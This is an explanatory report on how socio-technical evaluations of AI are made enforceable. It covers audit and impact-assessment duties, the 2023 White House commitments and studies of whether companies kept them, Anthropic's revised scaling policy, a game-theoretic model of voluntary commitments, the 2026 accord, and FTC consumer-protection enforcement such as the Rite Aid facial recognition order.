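# Making socio-technical evaluations of AI enforceable: the mechanisms tried and their results

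## What socio-technical evaluation is and what makes it enforceable

A socio-technical evaluation assesses an artificial intelligence (AI) system together with the people, organisation and setting around it. An ordinary model test measures only how well the software does on a fixed set of tasks. For a program that ranks job applications, a model test might compare its rankings with those of experienced recruiters. A socio-technical evaluation would also examine whether recruiters still read the lowest-ranked applications, and what happens to people whom the program ranks low at every employer they try.

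Most socio-technical evaluations are voluntary, so companies choose whether to do them, what to publish and whether to change anything afterwards. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, interviewed ten people from organisations that build AI models. One of them said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Governments have tried to limit this choice with audit requirements, compulsory impact assessments, product rules and consumer protection orders.

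### Three layers of evidence

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) sorts evaluations into three layers according to what the evaluator examines. All thirteen authors worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose products such evaluations would cover. They drew on safety engineering, where engineers using older methods checked how each component might fail and judged the whole system by the sum of those checks. This approach suits software much less than it suits a contained industrial process, because harm can come from the way people and machines interact.

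The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, such as outputs, training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers the people who use the system or receive its output. Here evaluators study whether the system works as intended when people use it, for which groups, and with what side effects. The systemic impact layer covers the economy, public institutions and the natural environment, where some effects appear only once large numbers of people use the system. Evaluators can work on all three layers at the same time.

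For example, suppose a software firm sells a bank a program that scores each job application from 0 to 100, and the bank's recruiters see the score before deciding whom to interview.

At the capability layer, an evaluator could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. She would also want to know whose careers the program learned from, and whether a high score predicts good work. For this she needs access to the program, its training data and its documentation, all of which the software firm holds.

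The human interaction layer concerns the recruiters and the applicants. Recruiters may overrule the score when they disagree with it, or they may stop opening applications below 50. Evaluators could help settle this with usage logs, interviews and an experiment in which recruiters judge the same applications with and without scores. The bank controls most of that evidence, though the logs may be on the software firm's servers. Records of applicants' sex, ethnicity or disability may not exist, and collecting them raises privacy problems.

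Systemic effects can arise when, for example, twenty banks buy the same hiring program, which may then repeat the same mistake across the industry. Human recruiters make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one overlooks may do well with another. Detecting a shared mistake requires following applications and hires across many employers for years, and no single company has those records. Weidinger and colleagues therefore thought that governments and other outside bodies were often best placed to evaluate systemic impact, while developers should be chiefly responsible for evaluating the capability layer and the firms that build applications for evaluating human interaction.

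Their review of the evaluations they knew of in October 2023 found that most were at the capability layer and few were at the other two. Reuel and colleagues later showed how thin reporting could be even for impacts that developers can assess before anyone uses a model. They scored 186 reports that developers had issued with new models, and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders, on seven subjects including bias, privacy and environmental cost. On a scale from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result), developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of that gap probably arises because the team searched for outside studies by subject, and so mostly found studies with something to report, whereas developers scored zero on any subject they left out. The scores also measure only how detailed the reporting was, not the quality of the evaluations.

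Outsiders cannot supply all the information that developers leave out. They cannot authoritatively establish where training data came from or how a company treats the workers who label data and moderate content. About 8 per cent of the developers' reports touched on those workers.

### Audits, certificates and impact assessments

Bogen (2025) warned in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, that people often use "auditing", "impact assessment" and "evaluation" interchangeably. The differences matter in law. In the table, the software firm is the developer (the "provider" in EU law) and the bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on or for people.

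| Term | Meaning | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | An examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding | An auditor compares the program's pass rates for men and women with a stated limit |
| Certification | A formal statement by an authorised body that a product or process meets a standard | A certifier confirms that the developer's testing procedure meets a published standard |
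| Conformity assessment | The EU procedure by which a company shows that a product meets legal requirements before selling it | The developer compiles the evidence before putting the program on the EU market |
| Impact assessment | A documented study, usually by the deployer, of likely effects on people and of measures to limit harm | The bank writes down whom the program might disadvantage and what it will do about it |

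Manufacturers may carry out the conformity assessment themselves for some products, but for others they need a notified body, a private or public organisation that an EU state authorises to do these assessments.

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) sets two further conditions for calling an evaluation an "audit". The auditor must work separately from the team that built the system, and the evaluation must serve accountability, meaning that someone intends to act on the findings.

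A first-party evaluation is done by the company responsible for the system, and a third-party evaluation is done by a body outside it. Sources differ on how to classify an outside auditor hired by the company. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, calls such contractors second-party auditors and keeps "third-party" for journalists, academics and others without a contract. Birhane and colleagues class anyone under contract as internal. If "third-party" only means outside the company, a law that requires a third-party audit does not settle who chooses and pays the auditor. Pollution control and company accounting offer evidence on that question.

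### Six points on which a duty can fail

A duty to evaluate has several parts, and a gap in one of them can undo the others.

1. Coverage: whom the duty binds. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while the firms using a model may know nothing of those weaknesses. A law that binds only the bank may therefore miss what the software firm knows.

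2. Required act: what the company must do. Testing, publishing, notifying a regulator and repairing a fault are separate acts, and a company that must only test may keep a bad result in a drawer.

3. Standard: what the evaluator measures against. Birhane and colleagues describe a range from loose ethical principles to exact thresholds. Their example of an exact one is the four-fifths rule in American employment practice. It uses the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If the program passes 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 21/30, or 0.70, and falls short of 0.80.

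4. Access to evidence: what the evaluator may see. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, treats the ability to feed in inputs and observe outputs as the minimum. Some questions also call for source code, training data or the model's internal parameters, and the evidence may lie with more than one company.

5. A capable checker: somebody with the skill, time and independence to verify the work. This may be a regulator, an auditor or a certification body. A filing requirement achieves little if nobody at the agency can read the file.

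6. Consequence: what follows from failure, whether that means failing to evaluate or failing the evaluation. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic papers on auditing from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and consultancies. Only some of the audits had led to the accountability their authors wanted, such as a recall, a redesign or a change of policy. Diakopoulos puts the reason plainly: audits produce information, and others have to act on it.

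### A duty to evaluate and a duty as to results

The standard and the consequence together determine whether a law creates a duty to evaluate or a duty as to results. A duty to evaluate requires a company to carry out or publish an evaluation, whatever the result, while a duty as to results requires it to reach a set level of safety or fairness. A bank that publishes an impact ratio of 0.70 has met a duty to publish but broken a duty to stay above 0.80. New York City's rules on bias audits of hiring tools impose a duty to evaluate.

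Reed and colleagues similarly distinguish rules about outcomes from rules about care or procedure. European data protection law mostly sets rules about outcomes. For example, the Dutch tax authority ran a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The data protection regulator rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for what the system does. By contrast, most of a deployer's obligations under the EU AI Act concern monitoring, training and oversight. A deployer can meet them and still cause harm, and Reed and colleagues warn that this kind of compliance tends to become box-ticking.

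The contrast is smaller in practice, because regulators issue guidance and are often lenient with companies that follow it. Reed and colleagues estimate that an apparently absolute duty then becomes something like due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee.

There is also a reason to impose both duties: a company that answers only for results has some incentive not to monitor closely, because monitoring creates records that a regulator can later use against it. A duty to evaluate removes the option of not looking. Legislators can also reduce the fear of disclosure with a safe harbour, which is legal protection for a company that follows a named standard or procedure. Reuel and colleagues recommend one for reporting in good faith. The drawback is that a company may keep its protection even when the results are bad.

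### The regulator's tools

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a study of how agencies get businesses to comply, arranges a regulator's responses to a breach as an enforcement pyramid. Persuasion forms the base, where most enforcement takes place. If it fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then escalates to civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence.

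Few AI companies need a licence, so the steps for them differ slightly. The regulator might start with guidance on testing hiring tools, then require the bank or the software firm to disclose results. Next, it can order the company to carry out an evaluation or correct a fault. The order can be a consent order, a settlement whose terms bind the company and carry penalties if it breaks them. Fines are more severe, and the last step is to take the program off the market. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates an AI market whose regulator has a shorter list of steps. In order of severity, it can request voluntary pledges, issue public advisories, compel disclosure, commission audits and impose financial penalties. It can also open an emergency investigation, but it cannot take a product off the market.

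The intermediate steps matter because the threat of a single drastic sanction is hard to believe. An agency that can only shut a television station down will almost never do so, because the public would not accept a shutdown for most offences, and the station's owners know this. If the agency has only small penalties, a company may gain more from a serious breach than it could lose. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a full range of sanctions, up to a severe one, allows the regulator to settle most cases by talking.

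They thought a cooperative start also helped inspectors gather evidence. Braithwaite had watched safety managers at coal mines take an inspector aside and lead him to hazards that head office had declined to pay to fix. Inspectors who arrived as tough law enforcers got little information.

The evidence for the enforcement pyramid is weaker than its fame suggests. Research on ninety-six Australian agencies identified a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. This fits the theory, but Ayres and Braithwaite conceded that the data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than others. Braithwaite lists later studies in the pyramid's favour in *Responsive regulation*, an overview on his own website. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, attributes part of its appeal to the professional autonomy it offers practitioners, which does not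 show that it works. He also complains that scholars reduced a broader theory to the pyramid alone. The broader theory gave outside groups a place in enforcement, because Braithwaite expects any regulator who deals with business without them to be captured by money. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) takes up a related approach, "smart regulation", in which third parties can apply pressure alongside the state.

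### AI Now's objection

All this assumes that a regulator can enforce a socio-technical evaluation. The AI Now Institute doubted this in 2023, calling such approaches "prone to vague and underspecified benchmarks". If nobody has settled which harms count, the people running an audit can steer it towards the least threatening questions. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithm auditing firms, said she would never take on an audit of Facebook, because its harms were too diffuse for any simple template.

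AI Now also objected that proposals for wider participation and better data access place the main burden on researchers and the communities that AI harms most, who have the fewest resources. It argued that large companies treat the expense of procedural rules as routine, and that audits draw attention away from outright bans.

The charge of vagueness is strongest where the law tries to define an outcome, such as fair hiring. Legislators who cannot agree on a definition can still specify who must evaluate, which records the evaluator may see and what the report must contain. A regulator can then check a report for omissions without having to define fairness. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists six things a report should disclose: who the auditors are, what they examined, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed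 the work. It scores 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models from 0 to 2 on each. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the auditors examined and 1.15 on method, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on selection and payment.

AI Now's examples partly support this reply. It contrasted sprawling audits with narrow inspections by regulators. In one such inspection, the Australian competition authority tested the travel site Trivago against a clear standard and could question its executives. AI Now also saw promise in making companies document how they design and oversee their algorithms.

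A law can make the company pay for the evaluation. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, reports businesses' objections that standards for compulsory audits are lacking and that one audit may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which weighs most on small firms. The agency nevertheless favoured requiring independent evaluation where the risk warrants it, and considered the cost manageable. It suggested saving money by sharing work on standards and by letting auditors run specific queries on a company's data without obtaining all of it. The query system saves money partly by limiting access, so an auditor may miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

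Better procedures do not answer AI Now's point about prohibitions. A bank can give its auditors full access and publish a complete report on a program that it should not be using at all. To stop the bank from using it, the law must either set requirements for the program's results or ban it outright, and legislators then have to decide which harms they will not accept.

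## The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about how they would test, secure and report on their most powerful AI models. The Biden administration recruited Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments were public, but no law required the companies to make them.

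### What the companies promised

The White House published the promises in a three-page document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and presented them as a first step towards binding rules. The table lists all eight. Its last column gives the signatories' average scores from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which are based on public evidence up to the end of 2024.

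| Subject | What each company promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | To have staff and outside experts attack new models in search of dangerous or discriminatory behaviour | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | To work towards exchanging information on risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| 3. Security of model weights | To protect the numerical parameters of unreleased models from theft, including theft by insiders | 17% |
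| 4. Reports from outsiders | To reward people outside the company who find and report faults | 34% |
| 5. Marking AI content | To develop watermarks or other means of identifying AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| 6. Public reporting | To publish the abilities, limits, safety tests and societal risks of major new models | 64% |
| 7. Societal risk research | To prioritise research on bias, discrimination and privacy | 55% |
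| 8. Public benefit | To build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and to support education about AI | 35% |

The commitments are narrow in scope. Those that mention particular models apply only to new models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023. For the companies that joined in September, officials changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. Under the first wording, a company that always trailed the leaders would not have had to red-team any model. Neither wording binds the bank in the hiring example, or a software firm that builds its program on an older model. The commitments therefore don't cover most of what happens between recruiters and applicants.

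The wording on societal risk makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its promise. The sixth commitment requires reports to include "discussion of the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias". A developer could satisfy this by measuring error rates for a dozen ethnic groups or by writing one paragraph admitting that the model may be biased. The seventh is looser: "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Nobody specified what powers these teams should have, or who would judge whether they had them.

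The White House also did not arrange for anyone to monitor the companies. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that some of the promises called for outside oversight but did not name an auditor. Morar and Trivedi (2023), both at the think tank New America, added in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* that the companies had accepted no deadlines or consequences for falling short and would consult civil society only at their own discretion. Morar and Trivedi wanted companies and outside groups to agree on interim reports, independent audits and penalties. Only the sixth commitment required the companies to publish anything about their progress.

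### Whether the companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues had to supply the missing standard themselves. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions worded from the White House text, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats and whether it reports on societal risks. For each of the 16 companies, they collected model documentation, blog posts, policies and research papers, but excluded leaks and press reports. A company earned a point only if its own published material showed that it had done what the question described. Two team members separately scored all 480 company-question pairs. They disagreed on about a quarter, often because the commitments were ambiguously worded, and the whole team settled those cases by discussion.

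The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent.

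Security of model weights had the lowest average score, at 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues list Palantir among the eleven, but their detailed results give it full marks. Using that score raises the average to 23 per cent.

The highest average, 92 per cent for marking AI content, is also misleading, because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images and the team gave them the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 per cent.

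The companies told the public much less about the subjects closest to socio-technical evaluation than about performance. All 16 reported what their models could do, but seven reported on societal risks and five on safety evaluations. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

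These scores measure disclosure. A company that protects its model weights well would score zero if it kept the details secret, though it may have good reason to hide them from thieves. Adobe red-teamed its image generator but received no point because it did not make clear which risks the testers had covered. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. Wang and colleagues knew of this conflict but awarded the point because they credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard.

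The scores also cannot show that the promises changed the companies' behaviour, because the team did not score the companies as they were before they signed or compare them with developers that never signed. The automated search covered company actions since the beginning of 2023, so some of the credited work may predate the first signatures by several months. Market pressure can explain other points, since every developer wants customers to know what its model can do. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments better.

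The companies' own accounts did not settle the matter either. Meta claimed to have met the promise on information sharing by publishing material about its models, which the team counted only as public reporting. Salesforce pointed to a scheme that pays people who find security flaws but did not say whether it covered AI systems. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as completion, fit each company's role in the supply chain, and require a progress report after, for example, six months. They single out Anthropic for praise because it maintains a page matching each of its commitments to what it has done. That page, which Anthropic last updated in July 2026, is still the company's own account of its conduct.

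### What developers report when they can choose

The study by Reuel and colleagues shows what developers disclose about social impact when they can choose, but it cannot test the White House commitments directly because it covers many companies that never signed them. It found developers' own reports much less detailed than outside evaluations. Reports that companies issued at a model's release averaged 0.56 out of 3 for detail, compared with 0.77 for universities.

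The same company can score very differently in the two studies. Anthropic got full marks for public reporting from Wang and colleagues, yet it averaged 0.51 out of 3 across the seven subjects that Reuel and colleagues examined. A yes-or-no question gives a brief account the same credit as a detailed one. The seven subjects also include models' energy use and the treatment of workers who label data, neither of which appears in the White House text.

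Reporting on bias and environmental impact declined over time, including within single companies. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early language models but only vaguely for its most recent release. The average for reporting on environmental impact fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The 2022 figure covers only four models, but the decline continued through quarters with much larger samples.

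The ten interviews suggest why. One developer said that in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay". Another said that "the environment has become a touchy subject" and that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Toxic or offensive output received more attention, which interviewees linked to the damage it could do to a company's reputation. Ten people are too few to show how common these motives are, but their accounts fit the pattern in the reports, where developers are most forthcoming about problems that would embarrass them in front of customers.

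Despite the overall decline, average detail rose from 0.28 to 0.66 in the third quarter of 2025, the last in the series, and detail on bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09. Environmental reporting declined further. Only eleven models appeared in that quarter, too few to establish a recovery.

Reuel and colleagues also left out every effect that depends on deployment, such as lost trust, inequality or changes in people's work. They studied general-purpose models before anyone had put them to a particular use, and they considered evaluating deployed systems a separate task that requires knowledge model developers often lack. The low scores they gave therefore concern the part of the work that developers are best placed to do. None of these reports would have shown, for example, whether a bank's recruiters stop reading applications that a model scores low.

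### How a company can withdraw a promise

The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, but nothing required them to keep the commitments that long. In March 2025 People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Anthropic had deleted the commitments from its site. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, had noticed the change. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company still intended to honour them. Nobody was monitoring compliance, so outsiders had little evidence of it besides his statement.

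A clearer case came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. This separate voluntary policy covers catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, but not bias. Under the original version of September 2023, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards whenever its models crossed a set level of capability, and would pause development and deployment if it could not do so in time.

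Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the general commitment to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned the more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry, writing that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It would still delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead over every competitor and could not yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was under control. It would also delay one if all competitors with such models had strong safety measures that Anthropic had not yet matched.

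Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

- The capability levels had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
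- One company could not meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described its top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

The argument behind these commitments was that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

The old commitment was weaker than many people had thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote in the policy's second version that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. They had already doubted that the company would ever pause. They also write that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would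 trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

They first reacted negatively to the change, but came to think that an honest statement of limits was better than a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the new risk reports, which Anthropic committed to publishing every three to six months. But thezvi wrote in a widely read blog post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments.

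Anthropic may have good reasons for the change, but it needed no one else's agreement to make it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of Anthropic's own governance. The company has agreed to an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer does not judge whether the safeguards work and cannot stop Anthropic from changing the procedures. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May 2026.

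### The case for voluntary measures

The most obvious advantage of the commitments is speed. The White House could announce them without a vote in Congress, where bills on AI often stall, and the companies agreed to start immediately. In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, Nonnecke (2023) thought they might be the strongest steps available in the United States at the time. She expected them to encourage secretive competitors to share information about common weaknesses, and to generate records that the Federal Trade Commission could use when a company deceives consumers.

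Voluntary measures also let companies experiment before legislators settle on a method. Anthropic's scaling policy is the best example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic. California, New York and the EU drew on these policies when they began requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. An early law might have made the capability thresholds of 2023 binding, and Anthropic later found those too ambiguous to apply.

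Nonnecke's legal argument concerns the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to make people or companies speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Washington Post v. McManus*, the court ruled against a Maryland law that required online platforms to publish information about the political advertisements they carried, because the law compelled speech. Nonnecke feared that a law forcing AI companies to open their data and models to the public would meet the same challenge and spend years in litigation. Voluntary disclosure avoids this challenge because the government does not compel it.

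The argument is weaker against some duties than others. The Maryland case concerned political advertising, which American courts protect especially strongly. A duty to give test results to a regulator in confidence raises different questions from a duty to publish them. Nonnecke also accepted that companies have financial reasons to write flattering reports, and the constitutional advantage of voluntary disclosure does not remove that incentive.

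### A model of promises with penalties

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) defend voluntary commitments more formally in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They use game theory to compare punishing every risky developer with punishing only those that broke a promise to be safe.

In the model, two developers race for a large prize, such as market dominance. At each step, a developer either takes safety precautions or skips them. Precautions take money and time, so a developer that skips them moves faster by a factor *s* > 1. A developer that skips them throughout the race has a probability *p* of a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained. The race is short, so the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way.

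Suppose the prize is worth *B*. Two careful developers finish together and get *B*/2 each. Two reckless ones also share the prize, but they work *s* times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − *p*, so each can expect *s*(1 − *p*)*B*/2 in the time a careful developer takes to earn *B*/2. Recklessness is better for the pair when *s*(1 − *p*) exceeds 1, or equivalently when *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*.

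A single developer faces a stronger temptation, because a reckless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. If it is equally likely to meet either kind, recklessness pays until *p* reaches 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* at 1.5, the value that Han and colleagues use in most of their simulations, there are three zones:

| Probability of disaster | Better for the pair | What developers tend to do without penalties |
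|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skipping precautions | Skip them |
| 33% to 78% | Taking precautions | Skip them |
| Above 78% | Taking precautions | Take them |

Only the middle zone needs intervention. A regulator that punishes all risk-taking may suppress useful innovation in the first zone, and early in a technology's life the regulator may not know which zone applies.

Han and colleagues therefore let developers promise in advance to take precautions. The agreement holds only if both sides join. A developer that joins and then cheats can be slowed down, either by its partner, which also loses some speed, or by an outside institution. A developer that refuses to join faces no penalty for taking risks, but it gains little by refusing, because those willing to promise also skip precautions when they have no agreement. The simulations run for many rounds, and developers tend to copy whoever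 is doing best. In the middle zone, adding the option to promise generally produced less reckless behaviour than punishment alone. In the low-risk zone, developers that refused to promise kept taking risks and went unpunished.

The result assumes that partners or the institution can see each violation and punish it effectively. When punishing a cheat slowed the partner as much as the cheat, developers that promised safety and ignored it could survive in the population. The White House commitments did not meet these assumptions, because in 2023 nobody had the job of detecting violations and the commitments contained no penalty. The model supports letting companies choose whether to make a promise, provided somebody can enforce it afterwards.

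The model also leaves out the people with whom socio-technical evaluation is concerned, such as customers, job applicants and bystanders. The reckless developer loses its winnings in a disaster, but nobody outside the two AI companies can lose anything, so "better for the pair" means better for those companies. If outsiders bear part of the harm, precautions become worthwhile at a lower probability of disaster, and some of the risk-taking that is better left unpunished in the model would be worth punishing.

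### The accord of September 2026

The White House returned to voluntary promises on 29 September 2026 with a one-page accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Donald Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that each company agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work, and have a committee of its board evaluate the auditor's reports.

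This goes further than the 2023 text on who checks the work, but the companies still choose much of what the auditor will check against. In December, *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik International, cited the White House as saying the companies would establish minimum standards for AI oversight by 31 January 2027. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path to self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

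Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) pointed out that it still states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). In the game-theoretic model, partners can police each other because they can slow down one that cheats. The signatories have no comparable power over one another, and a company that exposed a rival's failings would invite the same scrutiny of its own. The accord does leave open the possibility of writing its steps into law later.

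## Consumer protection law and company promises about AI

A company that makes a voluntary promise about AI can still face legal action if it misleads customers about whether it kept the promise. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce this prohibition against most AI developers and most companies that use their products, but banking regulators enforce it against banks. In the hiring example, the FTC could pursue the software firm but not the bank.

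### How a promise becomes enforceable

Suppose the software firm's website says that an outside auditor tests every version of the hiring program for bias, but no auditor has looked at it since the first version. The FTC would have to go through five steps.

1. Identify a representation. The FTC's policy statement on deception covers written and spoken claims, misleading omissions and failure to perform promised services. Investigators can easily compare the claim about the auditor with the firm's records. A promise to "empower" safety teams, like the one in the 2023 commitments, gives them much less to disprove.

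2. Show that it is likely to mislead. The test is how a customer acting reasonably would understand the claim, and the FTC does not have to prove that the firm meant to deceive anyone. Business customers count too. According to the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026), an appeals court in January 2026 upheld the agency's case against Corpay over its marketing of commercial fuel cards.

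3. Show that the claim is material, which the FTC explains as important to a customer's decision to buy or use the product. A bank that fears discrimination claims would probably care about bias audits. Someone planning a holiday with a chatbot may not care whether its developer exchanges information on risks with governments, although the companies promised in 2023 to work towards this.

4. Obtain an order. The FTC can litigate, but companies often agree to a consent order without admitting the allegations. Its terms may go well beyond the original wrong, as the law-firm blog Privacy World points out. The software firm might, for example, have to commission a bias audit every year for twenty years.

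5. Penalise a breach of the order. If the firm breaks it, the Justice Department can sue for civil penalties.

Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, notes that a company almost never pays in a first privacy case if consumers lost no money directly. Once the FTC has issued an order, the government can win a penalty for a breach without proving that it harmed anyone. The maximum was $41,484 per violation when she wrote. If the order came from a federal court, a breach is contempt, which requires stronger proof and seldom produces money in privacy cases.

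In September 2025 the government accused Dun & Bradstreet, which sells information about businesses, of breaking a 2022 order by giving customers inaccurate information before they renewed subscriptions. The company settled, and a court approved the civil penalty in January 2026.

The FTC can allege unfairness even when a company has promised nothing. It must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. An unfairness claim suits the job applicants in the hiring example, who never saw the software firm's website and may not know that a program scored them. But it requires more evidence than a deception claim, because the FTC must show injury rather than just a false statement.

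### Rite Aid's facial recognition system

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. According to the FTC's December 2023 complaint, the company did not tell customers about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it. The system compared visitors' faces with a watchlist of tens of thousands of people whom Rite Aid suspected of crimes in its shops, and alerted employees by phone when it found a match. For most people on the list, the instruction was to approach them, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

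The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never asked its first supplier whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy, even though the supplier expressly disclaimed responsibility for false identifications. Rite Aid did not ask the second supplier for test results either, although it knew about false matches by then. Staff uploaded blurry images from security cameras and phones, despite a supplier's warning that poor photographs were not useful.

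The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid failed to track how often alerts were wrong. In one five-day period, a single picture produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. Another, uploaded by staff in the Bronx, produced over 1,000 alerts in a few months, 99 per cent of them around Los Angeles. Anyone reviewing the alerts by location should have noticed both patterns.

Acting on false facial recognition matches, Rite Aid employees followed and searched customers, accused them in front of their families, and made some leave without their medicines. The FTC alleged that false matches were more likely in shops in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. Rite Aid's choice of shops added to the problem. About 80 per cent of all its shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 per cent of those with facial recognition were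 in other areas, according to a passage of the complaint quoted by the digital rights group EFF. A laboratory test of the software would not have shown where Rite Aid used it or how employees treated customers.

The FTC alleged that all this was an unfair practice. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court decided whether they were true.

A federal judge approved the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) in February 2024. It banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops or online for five years. The company had 45 days to delete the images it had used and every model or algorithm derived from them. It also had to tell other companies that had received this material to delete it.

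For other biometric surveillance systems, and for facial recognition after the ban, the order required a socio-technical evaluation before use and every year afterwards:

- Rite Aid had to test the system under conditions closely matching those in its shops, including the part that employees play. The tests had to measure how often the system was wrong and whether error rates differed by race, sex, age or disability.
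- A written assessment had to cover where the system would operate, what would happen to people it misidentified, and whether customers could avoid it and still use the shop.
- Employees had to record whether each alert was correct and what they did about it. Their training had to cover automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.
- Every month, Rite Aid had to review its watchlist and remove any picture that had led to two or more false matches.
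- Customers would normally receive written notice when the company added them to a watchlist or took harmful action against them. They could complain and get a written answer.

The FTC's order required Rite Aid to do more than evaluate its systems. The company had to stop using a system if it had no reliable scientific evidence that the outputs were likely to be accurate, or if it had reason to believe that errors might seriously harm customers and did not promptly remove the risk. This is close to requiring particular results, but the FTC set no maximum error rate, so the company and the agency could have disagreed about what "likely to be accurate" meant.

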